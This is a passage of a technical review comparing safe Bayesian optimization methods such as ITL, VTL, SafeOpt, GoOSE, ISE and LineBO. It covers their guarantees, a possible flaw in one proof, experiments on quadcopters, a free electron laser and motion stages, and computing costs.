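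The last step assumes diminishing returns, meaning that other measurements never make a measurement more informative. This holds for ITL if every certified point is a target, but it can fail when some are not, as with x = 1. In an example from the paper, a target has the same correlation with two independent certified points. If that correlation is 0.7, an exact measurement of either point alone provides 0.34 nats of information about the target, but the two together provide 1.96. A rule that scores only the next measurement therefore undervalues the first of the two. The paper also gives a weaker bound for cases where the assumption holds approximately.

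The bound doesn't help to plan a measurement budget. Its constant C grows as the certified points become more strongly correlated. With a prior variance of 1, C is about 400 for just two certified points with a correlation of 0.99. It is far larger on a fine grid, where neighbouring points are almost perfectly correlated.

For safe optimization, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured point is safe and the value at the returned point eventually comes within ε of the best reachable value. This takes at most (N_S + 1)·n' measurements, where N_S is the number of truly safe points and n' is the number of measurements needed to make the reducible uncertainty small enough. As in the proofs for SafeOpt and ISE, the bound allows for the certified set growing by only one point at a time.

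The reachable set in this theorem contains the points x for which

s(x) − β(η(x) + ε) ≥ 0,

starting from the seed and repeating as the set grows. This condition seems to be too generous. If the standard deviation at x is η, the model's mean can lie βη below the true value, and the lower bound lies another βη below the mean. The guarantee therefore needs a margin of 2βη, but the published proof allows for only half of that. In the example, η at x = 4 is 0.48, so with ε = 0.1 the published condition requires a true safety value of 1.16, while the corrected one requires about 2.1. The upper bound at x = 4 is only 1.9, so the corrected theorem wouldn't guarantee that x = 4 is ever certified, although a single reading of 1.2 at x = 3 is enough to do it.

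### The comparison with SafeOpt, GoOSE and ISE

Hübotter and colleagues compared the rules on three tasks.

| Task | Objective and safety function | Search space | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-dimensional function | the same | 500 points | 10 |
| "Island" in two dimensions | different | 2,500 points | 10 |
| Simulated quadcopter | different | four controller gains | 25 |

On the island, the algorithm had to find a good view of a coral reef to the north-east without leaving the land. The quadcopter had to fly to a new position and hover there, staying at least half a metre above the ground. The metric was simple regret, calculated for the point the algorithm would return (the certified point with the highest lower bound on the objective) instead of the best point measured so far. The paper plots this regret and describes the plots without giving numbers.

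ITL and VTL did at least as well as the competing methods on all three tasks, with a slight advantage for VTL. The competitors were ISE, ISE-BO, SafeOpt with the hypothetical-measurement test, and two versions each of SafeOpt and GoOSE, one with the true Lipschitz constants and one with constants estimated from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt converged much more slowly than ITL and VTL on the one-dimensional function and the quadcopter, even with the true constants. GoOSE failed on both. ISE did badly on the island because it ignores the objective, and ISE-BO did badly on the one-dimensional function and fell short on the island.

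Some of these results don't isolate the effect of the acquisition rule, because SafeOpt and GoOSE certified points with the Lipschitz test, while ITL and VTL used the posterior-only test. The fairest comparison is between ITL and the version of SafeOpt that uses the hypothetical-measurement test, since both certify points in the same way. That version of SafeOpt failed on the one-dimensional function because it didn't expand the certified set far enough, which Hübotter and colleagues attribute to its looking only one step ahead.

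GoOSE may also have been at a disadvantage. The original algorithm abandons a proposal that drops out of the optimistic set. Hübotter and colleagues describe this step in their text but omit it from their pseudocode. If their program followed the pseudocode, a single proposal that couldn't be certified would have stalled the whole run.

The experiments also provide little evidence for the main idea of expanding only towards possible optima. On the one-dimensional function, finding the optimum depended mostly on expanding the certified set, and the regret closely followed the size of that set. On the quadcopter, β was 10 and the objective was scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the objective's prior standard deviation was 1, the upper bound was close to 10 wherever the data were uninformative, so almost every unexplored setting that might be safe would have remained a target. On the island,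 ITL's first 100 measurements were spread fairly evenly, much like SafeOpt's. ITL's good results probably come more from using the model's correlations than from skipping unpromising regions.

Neither ITL nor VTL broke the safety limit in any of the 25 quadcopter runs. Constrained expected improvement, which isn't restricted to certified points, broke it on average in 1.6 of the first 50 iterations.

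### Weighting the targets by their chance of being best

ITL spread out on the island because it treats all possible optima in its target set alike. Points just outside the border usually remain possible optima, since the algorithm can neither measure them nor prove them unsafe. The target set therefore surrounds the certified set, so the algorithm expands in every direction.

Hübotter and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which weights each point by its probability of being the safe optimum. It draws several complete functions from the model, finds the best safe point of each, and uses those points as targets. In the five-point example, x = 4 would be the best safe point in about 42 percent of the draws and x = 0 in fewer than one in 1,000, so x = 0 would rarely become a target even if its upper bound were slightly above the cut-off.

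The weighted version found the optimum faster than plain ITL on the island task, but plain ITL was faster on the tasks that needed more difficult expansion. A likely reason is that an algorithm sometimes has to pass through points that are unlikely to be optimal, and the weighted version rarely makes those points targets.

### Projecting a promising point onto the border

*Safe Explorative Bayesian Optimization* (Chan, Paulson and Mesbah, 2023) presents a more direct method, developed with personalized plasma treatments in mind. As Bottero and colleagues describe it, the algorithm first finds the most promising point, whether or not it is certified. It then projects this point onto the border of the certified set and measures the most uncertain certified point near the projection.

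If the most promising point is the one with the highest upper bound on the objective, the method selects x = 4 as its target in the example. The closest certified point is x = 3, which is also more uncertain than its neighbour x = 2, so the method measures x = 3. It also measures x = 3 in the altered example, where ITL first measures x = 2 twice. The method resembles GoOSE, especially the version for the rotary drive, which measures the eligible border point closest to the proposal.

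The weakness of any projection is that the closest border point isn't necessarily the most informative one. Which point is closest can even depend on the units of the settings. Suppose the certified region contains all pairs of settings with a sum of at most 1, and the promising point is (2, 1). Under straight-line distance, the projection is (1, 0). If the user switches the second setting to units ten times smaller, so that its values become ten times larger, the projection moves to about (0.02, 0.98) in the original units. ITL and VTL measure closeness through the model's correlations, which don't change if the user also converts the kernel's length scales to the new units.

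A rule that targets one point also needs a way to drop it. If the true safety value at x = 3 is 0.9, measurements there will leave x = 4 with a safety interval of about [−0.4, 1.5], so x = 4 is neither certified safe nor ruled out. GoOSE uses the accuracy ε in its optimistic test to drop such targets. ITL and VTL keep x = 4 as a target indefinitely, but the gain from measuring x = 3 falls towards zero, so they measure other points instead.

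### When the model of the objective is wrong

ITL, VTL and the projection method depend on the model of the objective outside the certified set, just as GoOSE does.

An overly optimistic prediction mostly wastes time. Suppose the upper bound on the objective at x = 0 is 3.6, although the true value is poor. GoOSE with GP-UCB would propose x = 0 before x = 4 and begin by measuring x = 1, and a projection rule that used upper bounds would do the same. ITL and VTL would add x = 0 to their targets, which raises their scores at x = 1 from zero to 0.21 and 0.22, but both would still measure x = 3 first. Hübotter and colleagues similarly criticize GoOSE because, when the prior is uniform, it can use many measurements on a distant proposal that turns out to be poor.

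An overly pessimistic prediction is more serious. If the model wrongly rules out x = 0 as a possible optimum, as in the GoOSE example, ITL and VTL give the neighboring point x = 1 a score of zero. They therefore don't measure there either, although a surprising result might have revealed the mistake. Safety isn't affected, because certifying points as safe doesn't involve the objective.

Hübotter and colleagues prove that the true safe optimum stays in the target set with high probability, but only if the confidence intervals for the objective are valid. Their experiments don't deliberately test what happens when the model of the objective is wrong.

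The theory does allow a different β for each function, which offers some protection. Raising β to 2.4 for both functions would return x = 0 to the target set, but the lower safety bound at x = 1 would fall below 0, so the algorithm might not be able to measure x = 1, the only neighbour of x = 0. Raising β to 2.4 for the objective alone also returns x = 0 to the target set and leaves the certified set unchanged. However, more points then remain possible optima, so the algorithm expands more, and with a large enough β it expands in every direction again.

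## Finding the chosen point without checking every candidate

Every rule described so far picks the point with the highest score. The algorithm can score every candidate when there are only five, but it usually can't score every combination of six controller gains. In that case, the way it searches for the highest score affects which point it measures.

### What a grid costs

A grid with 25 values per setting has 625 points for two settings and about 244 million for six. Rules that predict how a measurement would affect other points also require comparing pairs of points. The table shows the work per step for two settings when 300 of the 625 points are certified.

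| Rule | Comparisons at each step | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted GP-UCB | one score per certified point | 300 |
| GoOSE | certified points with the current target | 300 per target |
| SafeOpt, and stage one of StageOpt | certified points with uncertified points | up to 97,500 |
| ISE | certified points with all points | 187,500 |
| VTL | certified points with targets | up to 187,500 |

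GoOSE also has to build its optimistic set, and ITL needs a covariance matrix with a row for every target.

In six dimensions, there are 390,625 times as many points and about 150 billion times as many pairs. At ten million comparisons a second, SafeOpt's 97,500 comparisons take a hundredth of a second, but the same step in six dimensions would take 47 years. Checking the widest intervals first, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do, avoids many of these comparisons, but the algorithm still has to compute the bounds at all 244 million points.

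A coarser grid takes less computation, but in safe optimization it can stop the search. In the earlier example with a single accurate seed reading of 1.0 and β = 2, the algorithm could certify a point only if its correlation with the seed was at least 0.89. For a squared exponential kernel, this means the point must lie within 0.47 length scales of the seed. If each setting runs from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.3, that distance is 0.14. Neighbouring points are 0.04 apart on a grid with 25 values per setting, but 0.25 apart on a grid with five. The algorithm therefore can't certify any new point on the coarser grid.

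### Particle swarms

*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning* (Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid with particle swarms because the grid method took too much computation for more than a few parameters. A swarm is a set of trial points, called particles, that move through the space of settings. Each particle moves partly towards the best point it has found and partly towards the best point any particle has found. Moving the particles only requires querying the model, so they can pass through uncertified settings without putting the machine at risk. Twenty particles making 100 moves each need 2,000 queries, regardless of the number of parameters.

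The algorithm then measures the best point that the particles visited. If the useful expanders lie along a narrow part of the border, the swarm can miss them, and a second search with the same data may pick a different point. The user also has more parameters to set, including, according to the SafeOpt software documentation, the number of particles in each swarm and a threshold that eventually stops the expansion.

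Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* that the swarm version changes how SafeOpt chooses points and needs extra adjustments to work well. Bottero and colleagues describe the swarm version as an approximation without exploration guarantees. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the swarm, as long as the algorithm checks the lower safety bound at the chosen point before measuring there.

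### One line at a time

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) instead introduces LineBO, an algorithm that searches along lines. LineBO draws a line through the best point so far, for example in a random direction, optimizes along it to a chosen accuracy ε, and then draws a new line through the best point it found. All the lines share one Gaussian process, so measurements on one line also inform the search on later ones. Searching a line with 1,000 candidates requires the same number of scores in 40 dimensions as in two. The safe version, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt to choose the measurements on each line.

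The direction of the search line can determine whether an expansion is useful. Suppose the row in the five-point example bends at x = 2, so that x = 0, 1 and 2 lie on one line and x = 2, 3 and 4 on another. If the search starts at x = 2, SafeOpt measures x = 1, the useless expander, if the first search line runs towards x = 1, but measures x = 3 if that line runs towards x = 3.

For random directions and no safety constraints, Kirschner and colleagues prove that the gap to the optimum after K lines is at most of order

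(ln(1/δ) / K)^(2/(dₑ − 1)) + ε,

where dₑ is the number of dimensions in which the objective actually varies. The algorithm doesn't need to know dₑ. Halving the first term takes about 1.4 times as many lines if dₑ is 2, 5.7 times as many if it is 6 and 23 times as many if it is 10.

Progress is faster near an optimum where the function is bowl-shaped. Searching each line then reduces the remaining gap by an average fraction of a/(bd), down to a limit set by ε, where a and b are the smallest and largest curvatures and d is the full number of settings. For a perfectly round bowl (a = b) in ten dimensions, this fraction is 10 percent, so about 22 lines reduce the gap to a tenth of its original size.

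With safety constraints, SafeOpt's guarantee still covers every measurement, but the algorithm may never find the best reachable point. If the safe set is convex, the straight line from the current point to the optimum is always safe. Kirschner and colleagues mention a U-shaped safe set as a case where this can fail. Suppose the seed is at the top of the left arm, the optimum is at the top of the right arm, and the objective is lower everywhere in between. The best point so far then stays near the top of the left arm, and the straight line from there to the optimum crosses the unsafe gap. SafeOpt on a full grid could reach the optimum by expanding the safe set down the left arm and up the right.

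In tests with safety limits, the line methods had clearly lower simple regret, averaged over 100 runs, than grid-based SafeOpt in two dimensions and the swarm version in higher dimensions. These tests favoured line searches because the safety limit applied to the objective itself. In the ten-dimensional test, the objective was a single round peak, so the safe set was convex.

In a ten-dimensional test without safety limits, Kirschner and colleagues found that a step of their method took roughly a tenth of the computing time of a step of GP-UCB over the full space. They note that the saving depends on the implementation, and their version of GP-UCB restarted its optimizer 50 times at each step.

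Tuning the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an accelerator that produces short X-ray pulses, required this speed. Experts selected between 5 and 40 settings for the algorithm to adjust. Each measurement averaged ten readings taken at 25 per second, which took 0.4 seconds, so the computation had to take well under a second. In one experiment, 600 steps took about 15 minutes and reached a higher pulse energy than the operators' previous setting. The safe version also kept the pulse energy above the lower limit that protects the laser's users from a weak beam. The test didn't include the limit on electron losses because the loss monitors were unavailable.

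Line searches also make the model easier to inspect. The operators could plot the predictions and measurements along each line and adjust the model if the two didn't match.

### Why ISE searches twice as many dimensions

ISE has to find a pair of points: a certified x to measure and a point z whose safety the measurement would reveal. With six settings, each pair has 12 coordinates, and a grid with 25 values per setting would contain about 6 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A continuous optimizer doesn't need a grid, but the ISE gain can have many local peaks, and the optimizer may stop at a low one.

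In higher dimensions, Bottero and colleagues borrow an idea from LineBO and search only along a new random line at each iteration. If both x and z stay on the line, the search has two dimensions, however many settings there are. A line with 1,000 points gives at most a million pairs of x and z.

The restricted search ignores what a measurement would reveal about points off the line. On the bent row, a line towards x = 1 would lead ISE to measure x = 1 for a gain of 0.115, although measuring x = 3 would gain 0.218. A later line can correct this, but that takes an extra measurement. The convergence theorem for ISE assumes that the algorithm finds the best x among all certified points, so it doesn't cover the line version. The four- and six-dimensional experiments described earlier tested line versions of every method, so they don't show how the full rules would compare.

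### SafeOpt as a series of optimization problems

Zagorowska and colleagues keep SafeOpt's maximizers and expanders but use a numerical solver to find them. At each step, the algorithm solves three kinds of problem. It first finds the highest lower bound on the objective among the certified points, to identify the maximizers. It then finds the maximizer with the widest interval. Finally, it looks for the widest expander by searching over two points at once, a certified x and an uncertified x' that a good result at x could certify. This last search, like ISE's, has twice as many dimensions as there are settings.

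There may be no expander, and many solvers can't detect this. Zagorowska and colleagues therefore replace the condition on x' with a penalty and maximize

w(x) − κ · max{0, −l'(x')}.

Here w(x) is the width at x, l'(x') is the lower safety bound at x' after the best plausible result at x, and κ is a weight the user chooses. If the penalty at the solution is zero, x is an expander, and the algorithm measures x or the widest maximizer, whichever has the wider interval. Otherwise it measures the maximizer. The formula in the 2022 paper has the wrong sign and would reward pairs that fail the test, but Zagorowska and colleagues give the correct sign in their 2023 paper.

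If κ is too small, the solver can miss a real expander. In the altered example, x = 2 is the only maximizer and x = 3 is the useful expander. With the correlations from the ISE example, the best plausible result at x = 1 leaves the lower bound at x = 0 at −0.02, so x = 1 scores 1.6 − 0.02κ. The point x = 3 has no penalty and scores 1.2. With κ = 1, the solver picks x = 1. The algorithm then finds that x = 1 isn't an expander and measures x = 2 instead. The same thing happens at every later step, so the search stalls just as restricted GP-UCB does. If κ is above 20, the solver picks x = 3.

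The solver can also miss the best point. Zagorowska and colleagues use pattern search, which evaluates a few points around the current one, doubles its step size after an improvement and halves it after a failure. It stops when the step is small enough, often at a local optimum that depends on the starting point. In the 2023 paper, they sample points from the whole space, pair each certified point with the nearest uncertified one, and start the expander search from one of these pairs so that it begins near the border of the certified set.

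In a simulation of a ball-screw drive with three gains, starting near the border reduced the total time from 27 seconds to about 3. When the samples were evenly spread, however, the final certified set covered 31 percent of the space with 100 samples but only 0.3 percent with 700. With more samples, the starting pairs lay closer to the initial safe points, and the expanders stayed close to those points too.

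Both runs found nearly the same gains, so the smaller certified set did no harm here, but it could if the optimum were further away. In another run, with 300 randomly drawn samples, the algorithm measured one of the initial safe points again. Because the simulation had no noise, the result was identical and triggered the stopping rule. The algorithm returned a controller with a cost of 20, compared with 5.7 in the other runs.

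SafeOpt's convergence argument requires the algorithm to measure the point with the widest interval among all maximizers and expanders, and a local solver can't guarantee finding it. The 2022 paper leaves the solver's effect on convergence and safety to future work. Safety is easier to protect than convergence because the algorithm can recheck the lower bound at the solver's final point. This check is worthwhile because solvers often allow small constraint violations, up to a tolerance that was 0.01 in the ball-screw simulation.

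### Computing time or measurements

Zagorowska and colleagues also tuned four gains on a real precision motion stage, where each measurement lasted 1.2 seconds.

| Method | Trials | Total time | Average per trial | Position error (scaled) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt on a grid | 50 | 253 min | 304 s | 136.7 |
| SafeOpt with a solver | 100 | 37 min | 22 s | 23.3 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 min | 11 s | 31.7 |

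They report a nearly seven-fold saving in computing time over the grid version, but their method ran 100 trials and the grid version only 50, so the saving per trial is almost 14-fold. It would have grown with more trials, because the grid version was taking 20 minutes per trial by the time they stopped it.

The expander search took most of the time in both versions of SafeOpt. The grid version updated the model separately for every certified grid point. Some of this work was avoidable, because the earlier formula for the hypothetical measurement gives each new lower bound without updating the model.

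The grid version's controller was also worse than the one from the machine's built-in tuner, whose error was 52.6. The grid version could choose only grid points and had half as many trials as the solver version, so the difference in error doesn't come from the search method alone.

On this machine, 100 measurements take only two minutes, so most of the solver version's 37 minutes went on computation. Faster computation is less useful when measurements are slow. In the 2022 simulation of the ball-screw drive, the solver version took 17 seconds with eight measurements, and SafeOpt on a grid of 2,500 points took 56 seconds with five. If each measurement on a real drive took a minute, the grid version would finish in about 6 minutes and the solver version in about 8. The solver version would finish first only if each measurement took less than 13 seconds. It did find a better controller, with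 a cost of 3.4 instead of 4.3.

Stopping earlier can also shorten the total time. In the same simulation, looser stopping rules reduced the total from 268 seconds to 35, mainly because the algorithm took 4 measurements instead of 25. The time per step fell only from 10.7 to 8.8 seconds, and the cost of the final controller rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Making the solver less precise did reduce computation, cutting each expander search from 4.5 seconds to 0.1.

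The spinal stimulation study ran 564 trials over ten weeks, an average of one every three hours, so even five minutes of computation per trial would hardly have mattered. Each trial also takes up a patient's time and carries some risk, so a slower search is worthwhile if it saves a few trials. On the laser, a slower search would delay every measurement.

In very long runs, updating the Gaussian process becomes the bottleneck, no matter how the algorithm searches for the next point. The time for each update grows with the square of the number of measurements, and Kirschner and colleagues put the practical limit at a few thousand steps. They suggest keeping only a fixed number of recent measurements or fitting a separate model on each line. Both make updates faster but discard information that could have been used to certify points on later lines.
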